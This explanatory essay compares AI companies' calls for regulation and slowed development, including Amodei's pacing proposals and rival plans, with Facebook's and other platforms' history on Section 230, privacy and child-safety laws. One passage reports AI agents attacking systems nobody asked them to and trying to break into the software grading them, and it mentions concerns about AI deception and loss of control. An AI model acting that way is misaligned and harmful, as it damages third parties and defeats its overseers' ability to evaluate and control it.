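# Why AI companies ask to be regulated when social media companies resisted, and what the requests show

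## What have AI companies asked governments to do?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have asked governments to regulate their industry, and in 2026 some of them asked for laws that would slow their own work. Social media companies, by contrast, spent most of their history resisting regulation, and firms in older industries have seldom asked a legislature to restrict them. The best-known early request from an AI company came on 16 May 2023, at a hearing on AI rules held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, less than six months after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

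According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government require both licensing and testing for developing and releasing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked about independent laboratories that would publish scorecards on each model. Altman called this a great idea and said that independent audits were very important. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, so that a careless developer might go out of business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

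IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked for a milder approach called "precision regulation", in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, people would have to be told when they were dealing with a machine, and companies in high-risk fields would have to assess their systems for bias and other harms. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Montgomery answered, "I don't think so." Montgomery said only that some tools might need a licence.

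Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large corporations coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Several senators had social media in mind. Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice with social media companies and had failed to act in time. Durbin said he did not want to repeat the hands-off approach behind Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming any such protection, but when Graham asked whether a person harmed by the product could sue under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise.

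### How far the requests would bind the companies

Durbin's remark covered two companies that wanted rather different things, and later requests have varied even more. A call for regulation is a public request by a company or its staff that government set binding rules for their own industry. A call to be slowed is a narrower request, in which the company or its staff ask government to limit how fast the industry develops or releases its product. Many calls for regulation include no call to be slowed. Ranking the requests by how much they would constrain the company making them is the easiest way to see this.

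Disclosure rules constrain a company least. It must publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents, but can otherwise build and sell what it likes. Compulsory testing and audits go further because outsiders check the company's account of its own product, though a bad result doesn't necessarily stop a sale. Under licensing, the company needs permission before it builds or sells. A government with the power to block releases can stop a particular model it judges too dangerous. Limits on the speed of AI development go furthest, because they can hold a company back even when nobody has found anything wrong with its model.

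The order in the middle of this scale is debatable. A licence that every applicant receives constrains a company less than a veto that an agency actually uses, but Altman's licence would have covered development as well as release, so it would have applied earlier in a company's work than a power over finished products. The step to limits on speed is clearer. Tests and licences can delay a model, sometimes for months, but only as a by-product, and a company that learns to pass quickly can move quickly. Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without halting development.

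### From disclosure to a power to block

Companies did not move up this scale in order. Altman's requests in 2023 were already well up it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals, then settled on disclosure, near the bottom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company expected that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write better-targeted rules. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and argued for a federal disclosure standard.

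According to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's recommendations were better for safety than those of other companies, but it still "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency". By that account, even Anthropic was asking for less in 2025 than Altman had asked for at the 2023 Senate hearing.

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown how serious a threat AI posed to computer security. He now wanted the US to treat frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research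 that could speed up the other dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add safeguards against political favouritism.

The proposal went beyond President Trump's executive order on AI. Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Half of the legislative framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay concerned developers. The other half, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, dealt with investment in society's ability to withstand attacks.

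In June Amodei said that harsher measures might become necessary if AI systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he advised against adopting them before the evidence supported them. He did not ask for a limit on speed.

Altman and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, set out their own plans within a few weeks. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three plans. All three men wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before the public could use them, and all wanted the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened. Hassabis preferred a standards body that industry would fund and government would oversee, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. The new body's reviews would be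 voluntary at first and might later become a condition of market access. Altman proposed a US-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. None of the plans limited the pace of development.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

That changed on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The phrase in the title came from an open letter AI company employees published in July.

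Two developments over the summer had persuaded Amodei. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei wrote that this had drastically sped up progress at Anthropic and across the industry since about the start of the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing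 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incident is documented, while the six to twelve months is Amodei's own forecast. The argument does not depend much on the exact figure, because if capabilities grow faster than the methods for controlling them, the gap widens no matter when the first disaster happens.

Amodei also explained why he had not asked for this earlier, since an open letter had called for a pause in 2023. He said a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for such faults would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show these faults, so researchers can study them directly, and Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

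This is a good reason to delay technical research on control, but a weaker reason to delay everything else. Amodei also lists public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down, and legislators could have used extra time to deliberate in 2023 regardless of what the models could do. He partly answers this in his June essay, where he argues that rules written before anyone knew what form the risks would take would probably have missed them. Readers who accept that argument will find it reasonable that disclosure came before pacing, while those who think agencies and laws take years to build will conclude that three years were lost.

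The September plan has three steps, and Amodei does not insist on their order:

- Each frontier company gives access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
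- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators make it possible to check whether a company that has promised to go slower is doing so. Amodei committed Anthropic to that step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies. The limit on speed comes from the agreement among companies, not from the evaluators. Amodei's idea of pacing is also partly conditional, in that companies should take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators should confirm that they have.

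### The statements of 30 November 2026

Eleven weeks later, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all spoke again on the same day. The companies had meanwhile signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed nothing. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presented the statements together as pleas from the companies "to be slowed down or stopped". That description fits Amodei's statement reasonably well and the others less well.

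*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sketched a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details at length. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a commercial release, as in the June proposal, but it could now also block training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

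The most concrete request in any of these documents is the speed limit Amodei proposes on AI self-improvement. When a company has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than before, it would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would not forbid the company to sell the model in the meantime. Amodei wants the waiting period to draw a line between harmless and dangerous degrees of self-improvement. AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data, and he sees no harm in that. At the other extreme is "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

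Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much the wait would slow AI progress, on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The median result is a delay of about two months in fully automating AI research, and of three and a half to five months in automating nearly all white-collar work. Lifland stresses that both figures are highly uncertain, though they suggest that the wait is a real but modest constraint. Lifland would like a longer period, and thinks the best course would be to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

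Amodei asks for slower AI development but still rejects a pause. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Two further points in the November essay affect how much the law would bind Anthropic. The first is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. An industry can use preemption to replace many strict rules with one lenient rule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The second is liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the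 Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei is thus rejecting in advance the kind of legal shield that Section 230 gave to online platforms.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards in place, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor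 what the models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. If a model assigns probability *pᵢ* to each word *i* in a text of *N* words, based on the words before it, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The measure takes little computation and is exact, provided that everyone uses the same text and divides it up in the same way. It does not directly measure what a model can do with tools or whether anyone can control it, so it could mark a threshold without settling whether a developer may cross it.

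Constantin notes that the two executives do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. That is harsh, since the proposal at least accepts that some models should wait for safeguards. But because it does not specify a limit or who would check compliance, it is hard to say what OpenAI would have to do differently if everyone agreed to it.

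Hassabis endorsed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that day but made no proposal of his own. Burnham's core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham also wanted developers to disclose the risks they find and independent experts to test the most powerful models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), Hassabis wrote that human oversight and evolving safety standards were essential as development accelerated, and that he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance between risk and benefit. He had backed the direction of Amodei's September essay, but he did not ask for slower development in this endorsement.

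### Which requests concern speed

Amodei's September and November essays are the only clear calls to be slowed among the main requests.

| Request | Strongest constraint in it | Does it concern speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A licence that an agency can revoke | No |
| IBM, May 2023 | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Disclosure laws | No |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Government power to block a release | No |
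| Hassabis, July 2026 | Review before release, voluntary at first | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Yes |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and power to block training | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Capability thresholds that require proof of safeguards | In part |
| Hassabis, November 2026 | Human oversight and evolving standards | No |

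The OpenAI statement is hard to classify because its thresholds would limit how capable a model may be, not how quickly a company may reach that capability. A developer whose safeguards were always ready would never have to slow down, but in practice safeguards may well lag, and the thresholds would then slow development. Altman and Brockman also want the limits to come from an agreement among AI companies, while Amodei's November essay is addressed to legislators. VandeHei and Allen quote its reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

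### Where the companies differ

AI companies disagree more than their executives' essays suggest. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the main policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta at the start of November 2026 and found that the most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development.

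Anthropic's and Meta's positions are the furthest apart. Anthropic wanted a new agency with power to test and block models, and raised the possibility of a treaty with China on slowing recursive self-improvement, similar to the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected review before release. He thought a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead. Meta would instead lend the government technical staff and partly trained models during training, so officials would learn about a model early but have no power over it.

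The other three companies' proposals fall between these. Google proposed a new body, funded by industry and supervised by government. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify its own compliance to this body. Annual audits would at first check mainly whether the developer had followed its own stated process, so a developer could pass with a weak process if it followed it. Microsoft's main statement, from 2023, is stricter in some ways, proposing licences for the most powerful models and for the data centres that train them. OpenAI wanted to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing US government body, as the central tester, but did not address whether the center should be able to halt a release. OpenAI's published agenda is weaker on this point than the 2023 Senate testimony of its chief executive, Altman, who said an agency should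 be able to revoke a developer's licence.

The companies also disagree about preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. OpenAI treated state laws as an interim step toward a national standard. Google appeared to defer to federal authority on national security but took no explicit position on preemption. At the time of the comparison, Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. The minimum Amodei set out on 30 November is rather more demanding than that proposal.

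Pielemeier and colleagues conclude that the companies have offered a variety of proposals without clear rules, and that governments still need to assign responsibility and liability. The proposals are vaguest about when a rule would start to apply. Google's duty to certify begins with a "significantly more capable" release, and Amodei's waiting period begins with a model of "significantly greater capabilities". Officials could not tell from either phrase which models count, and a company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that no single step was significant. Amodei calls the November text an early outline, so a bill could still define the threshold. Until one does, a company can support the principle without knowing or saying which of its own models would have to wait.

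## How did social media companies deal with regulation?

Up to 2018, social media companies fought most of the rules proposed for them. Over the next three years Facebook, the largest of these companies, asked for new laws, often in terms that resemble what AI companies say now. Durbin's surprise in 2023 reflected a common view that social media companies had fought every proposed rule, which describes the period up to 2018 better than the three years after it.

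### The protection of 1996

Today's platforms started with a legal advantage they had not had to ask for, because Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. Its main clause forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else supplied. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if a website hosts the letter, the victim can usually sue only the person who wrote it. A second clause protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Neither clause covers what a company writes itself, and federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply.

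Legislators thought Section 230 was necessary because of two New York court cases. In 1991 a judge found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had no more chance to check the contents than a bookshop has. In 1995 another judge found that its competitor Prodigy could be responsible for a user's post, because Prodigy had rules on content and removed posts that broke them. A service that tried to keep its forums decent therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored them. Two House members, Republican Christopher Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to reverse this. They also wanted the young industry to grow without much interference, and no small firm could have checked every message before it appeared.

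In 1997, a federal appeals court read Section 230 broadly in *Zeran v. America Online*. Someone had posted offensive advertisements listing Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and Zeran argued that America Online should have acted once it knew. The court held that Section 230 protected the company from liability for users' posts even after it received a complaint. Most later courts followed the ruling, and platforms came to treat Section 230 as the foundation of their business.

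In 2017, senators proposed a bill to let victims of sex trafficking sue websites that had knowingly helped traffickers. The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Facebook and Google, opposed the bill at first but supported it that November, after the senators had narrowed the text. The bill became law in 2018.

Free-speech groups with no stake in the platforms' profits also defend Section 230, because a service liable for every post would have reason to delete anything that might bring a lawsuit, including a good deal of truthful criticism. The argument is weaker for things a company does itself, such as choosing which posts to recommend or sending notifications that draw people back to the app. Much of the later dispute over platform harms is about whether courts should treat these as publishing other people's speech or as designing a product.

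Outside the United States, Facebook had no such protection and tried to prevent new rules. As Meyer recounted in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* (2019), the company told German officials that its own moderation made a hate-speech law unnecessary. It also lobbied quietly against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Both efforts failed. Germany passed its law in 2017, giving large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove plainly illegal posts, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The GDPR, in force since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Within the United States, Facebook gave $200,000 to a campaign against a California privacy measure that was heading for the ballot in 2018.

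In its federal lobbying disclosures, Facebook reported spending about $350,000 in 2010, $12.6 million in 2018 and $19.7 million in 2020. The disclosures list the subjects its lobbyists raised but not the positions they took, so the totals don't show how much Facebook spent opposing regulation. Facebook spent more on lobbying after it began asking for regulation than it had before.

### Facebook asks for rules

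Facebook's position changed after March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. On 10 April Mark Zuckerberg testified before a joint hearing of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees. He told Senator Lindsey Graham that the real question was what the right regulation would be, not whether there should be any, and agreed to send the senators proposals. That same month Facebook endorsed a bill requiring disclosure of who pays for online political advertisements, and withdrew from the campaign against the California privacy measure.

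Zuckerberg became more specific on 30 March 2019, when he called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (a user's right to move data from one service to another). The Washington Post published his article, which also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *The internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas*.

Zuckerberg suggested that outside bodies set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them, and that the law set a minimum for what platforms must prohibit. Every major service would publish quarterly figures on what it removed. He also wanted common standards for verifying who was behind a political advertisement, and a legal guarantee that users could move their data between services in a standard format. Facebook already published removal figures, checked the identity of political advertisers in many countries,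 and supported a project to build the data format. The law would therefore have required some of what Facebook was doing anyway, while a smaller competitor might have had to start from nothing.

Privacy was different, because Facebook earned its money by using personal data to target advertisements. Here Zuckerberg asked other countries to adopt rules like the GDPR, which his company had recently lobbied against, and to penalise companies such as Facebook for their mistakes. His conditions were that companies should remain free to use information for safety and to provide their services, that no country should require them to store data locally, and that there should be a common framework "rather than regulation that varies significantly by country and state". The word "state" mattered because California had passed a privacy law in June 2018 that would take effect in January 2020, and the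 industry's trade groups were asking Congress for a federal law that would override it. The article is equally consistent with wanting strong privacy rules everywhere and wanting to be rid of California's.

Meyer thought that Facebook had accepted regulation as inevitable and now mainly wanted to avoid a different set of rules in each country. Nick Clegg, then its chief lobbyist, warned of "an ever-more Balkanized Internet". The day after Zuckerberg called for rules on content, Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, replied that handing censorship to the government would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A company risks little in Washington by asking for a law that American courts would probably strike down, but Zuckerberg was also addressing European governments, which the First Amendment does not bind.

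Zuckerberg made the second major request in Brussels. On 17 February 2020, he wrote in the Financial Times that good regulation "may hurt Facebook's business in the near term" but would be better for everyone over time (Drozdiak, *Facebook CEO Zuckerberg looks to calm 'tech lash'*, 2020). He offered to consider outside audits of the company's moderation. The previous weekend, he had suggested a new liability category somewhere between newspapers, which people can sue for what they print, and telephone companies, which are not responsible for what their customers say. Drozdiak wrote that Facebook had lobbied for years against tough rules and was now "pleading for new rules for the good of its business".

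Facebook published a white paper, *Charting a Way Forward*, the same day. In it, Facebook asked governments to judge platforms by their systems, such as those for reporting posts and appealing decisions, rather than by individual posts they missed. It suggested that governments could also set targets, such as a ceiling on how often users see prohibited material. Facebook warned that strict deadlines for removing posts would push companies to delete too much. The German law it had tried to prevent centred on such a deadline. The EU was then preparing new laws on platform liability, and its regulators were investigating Facebook over privacy and competition. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, met Zuckerberg that day and said afterwards that the proposals did not go far enough.

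In March 2021 Zuckerberg proposed changing Section 230. He told a House committee that large platforms should have to earn its protection by showing that they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. A third party would define what was adequate, in proportion to the platform's size, and a company would not lose its protection because its systems missed one illegal post. This was a real concession compared with the unconditional protection granted in 1996, but Facebook, with tens of thousands of people working on safety and moderation, could make it more easily than almost any other company. A month earlier, three Democratic senators had introduced a tougher bill, the SAFE TECH Act, which would have removed the protection from paid content, including the advertisements that supplied nearly all of Facebook's revenue. Zuckerberg's proposal did not exclude advertisements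 from the protection, and Congress passed neither measure.

Each time Facebook asked for a rule, a stricter one was already in force or under discussion. The requests are therefore weak evidence that it wanted more regulation than it would otherwise have faced, though they may have been sincere, since a company can honestly think one rule better than another. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 relies heavily on systems, audits and public reporting, much as the white paper had suggested, though with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. But the company's position had changed by January 2025, when Zuckerberg accused Europe of institutionalising censorship through its laws and said he would work with President Trump to resist governments that pressed American companies to censor more.

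### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) shows how the companies behaved when Congress was considering a specific bill. Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in February 2022, a few months after the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal research on teenagers.

The bill would place a "duty of care" on platforms, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harms, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The version before the Senate in 2024 also required the most protective settings by default for minors, a way to switch off personalised recommendations, tools for parents, and yearly public reports based on independent audits of the largest platforms. Because the duty would cover features that keep young people scrolling, it would affect the core of the product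 far more than anything Zuckerberg proposed in 2019.

Companies were more willing to support laws that would mainly burden other companies. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, was the first large platform to support the bill, in January 2024, breaking with its trade group, NetChoice. Microsoft and X followed, and Apple did in 2025. Most of them had comparatively little to lose. Snapchat is used largely for messages between friends, Apple and Microsoft have no large social network for teenagers, and X's chief executive testified that teenagers made up less than 1% of its American users. Meta, formerly called Facebook, did not endorse the bill. It preferred laws requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before a child downloaded an app, which would put much of the work on Apple and Google.

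Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argued instead in *Meta Won't Fight Online Kid Safety Regulations* (2024) that Meta is quite happy with internet regulation because it holds back potential competitors. This explanation fits the 2021 proposal on Section 230 well but fits KOSA poorly, since Meta never endorsed the bill and NetChoice, to which Meta belongs, campaigned against it.

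The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, as part of a larger package. A House committee approved a weaker version that September, but the House leadership never brought it to a vote, even after X helped the sponsors revise the text in December. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025.

By the summer of 2026, the House and Senate each had their own bill. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the Senate bill had 76 co-sponsors and kept the duty of care. The House bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, would instead require platforms to maintain "reasonable" policies against a shorter list of dangers (physical threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception), which leaves out depression, eating disorders and compulsive use. A platform could probably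 satisfy the House bill by writing sensible procedures and following them, while the Senate bill might also require it to defend the design of its feed.

The industry disliked both bills, but the House version less. NetChoice said the House version was a real effort to improve on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime" but was still unconstitutional. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more familiar with a "reasonable" standard than with a duty of care. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, thought the House version would help companies get lawsuits against them thrown out.

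The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, eleven more than the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports objections from opposing sides. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, feared that the bill would shield companies from responsibility for how they design their products. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, replied that the bill set a minimum and that states could still pass stricter laws, including their own duty of care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that platforms would demand identity documents or face scans from all users to identify minors. This objection applies to almost any law that treats children differently online, and neither chamber has a good answer to it.

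On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and related bills. The package also covers AI companies, as Birnbaum reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026). It would require OpenAI and Anthropic to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots.

The bill then stalled again when Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked Blumenthal's request to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. In October Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described the duty of care as a red line for members of both chambers. By mid-November attention had moved to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that senators had added a different measure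 to that bill, by Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. Despite nearly five years of hearings, an earlier vote of 91 to 3 and the support of several large companies, KOSA had not become law and was still without a final vote in either chamber.

### What the courts did instead

Congress did pass one narrower law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok and X supported it. Australia went much further in December 2025, when it barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms.

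The larger changes in the US came from lawsuits. Plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps rather than over particular posts, and social media companies lost cases in New Mexico and California in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* (2026) reported in June that Meta had sought immunity from such claims while it faced thousands of lawsuits, citing proposed legislative language and a source familiar with the matter. In 2021, Zuckerberg had offered to make Section 230 immunity harder to keep.

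In August Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion during a federal trial in Oakland, California, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The sum is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states had accused Meta of designing features to addict children and of hiding the harm. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had told the jury that the company put profit before safety and measured success by how often and how long people used its products.

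Unlike any of Facebook's own proposals, the terms would restrict use of the product, though they still need a court's approval. According to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026), teenagers would by default be limited to two hours a day across all of Meta's platforms and could open little except messages and settings between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta would have to estimate users' ages and let outsiders test its method every year. Parents supervising an account could change the settings.

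About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on whether TikTok, Snap and YouTube limit teenagers' use and reach their own settlements. In its announcement, Meta (2026) said that teenagers move between dozens of apps and that all platforms should adopt the same measures. The worry is reasonable, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Amodei gives the same reason for wanting a law on pacing rather than a promise by one company. Meta, however, made the argument after agreeing to the limits in the middle of a trial, and it wanted its competitors to be under them too.

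### How the AI requests differ

Facebook's requests and those of the AI companies differ on four points, though not always by as much as the usual contrast suggests.

| Point of comparison | Facebook, 2018–2021 | AI companies, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the request came | At least 14 years after the company's founding | Less than six months after ChatGPT's release |
| Did it follow a scandal? | Yes | Not in 2023; the September 2026 request followed an incident |
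| Did it touch the core product? | Mostly no, apart from privacy | Yes, with licences, tests or power to block models |
| Did it ask for less speed? | No | Only from September 2026, and mainly from Amodei |

The timing was very different. By 2018 Facebook had more than two billion users, a settled business model and a clear idea of which rules would hurt it. In May 2023 Altman and the senators had much less information. A company can still risk little by asking early, because it has little existing business to give up and there may be no bill close to passing. Altman was also not the first technology executive to ask for AI rules. Drozdiak mentions that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, went to Brussels in January 2020 to discuss regulating AI, shortly before the EU was to present its plans.

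Zuckerberg was responding to a breach of users' privacy, and Facebook had already lost much of the public's trust because of it. OpenAI was popular in 2023 and faced no scandal or comparable pressure, which counts in the AI companies' favour. This counts for less in 2026, because Amodei's September essay came after the Hugging Face incident, when lawmakers were already considering rules for AI, though Amodei worried more about future attacks than about that one.

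Social media and AI companies differed most in whether they asked for rules on their core product. Facebook's feed ranks posts to hold people's attention, and the company makes money from that attention through advertisements. Zuckerberg's request for a GDPR-style privacy law had some substance, because such a law would have affected the advertisements. But he never asked for rules on how the feed ranks posts or how long people spend on it. The licence Altman proposed would have applied to the AI model itself.

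Part of the contrast is between companies rather than industries. Meta, which is both a social media company and an AI company, opposes government review of AI models before release. OpenAI prefers a single national standard for AI, which is similar to Facebook's position on privacy in 2019.

Large companies had asked for regulation before, so Durbin's word "historic" is wrong if it means that none had. The American telephone monopoly had accepted regulation and argued for it long before Facebook, and Durbin himself had questioned Zuckerberg at the joint hearing in April 2018 where Zuckerberg said he would welcome the right rules. The word better fits Altman's request for a licence for the product itself, which came within months of the product becoming popular and without a scandal to force the question. But Altman did not ask the Senate to slow his company down. Facebook made no request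 of that kind either, and no head of a leading AI company did until Amodei's essay in September 2026.

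## Why do few industries ask to be slowed down?

Companies seldom ask for limits on their own industry because they would pay most of the cost, while most of the benefit would go to other people. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the companies usually win the political fight too. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $100 million and would be worth $4 to each of 250 million people. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But five companies can organise much more easily than 250 million people, and each has reason to spend millions fighting the rule. Hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend $4, especially since people who stay at home get the same benefit if the rule passes.

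James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, developed the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a rule would burden an industry and benefit the whole public a little, Wilson expected the industry to block it unless a scandal or a determined campaigner roused the public. In what he called client politics, a small group gains and everyone else bears a small burden. Such rules tend to pass quietly because nobody who bears the burden has enough reason to object. So when an industry asks for a rule, people suspect that it expects to be the small group that gains.

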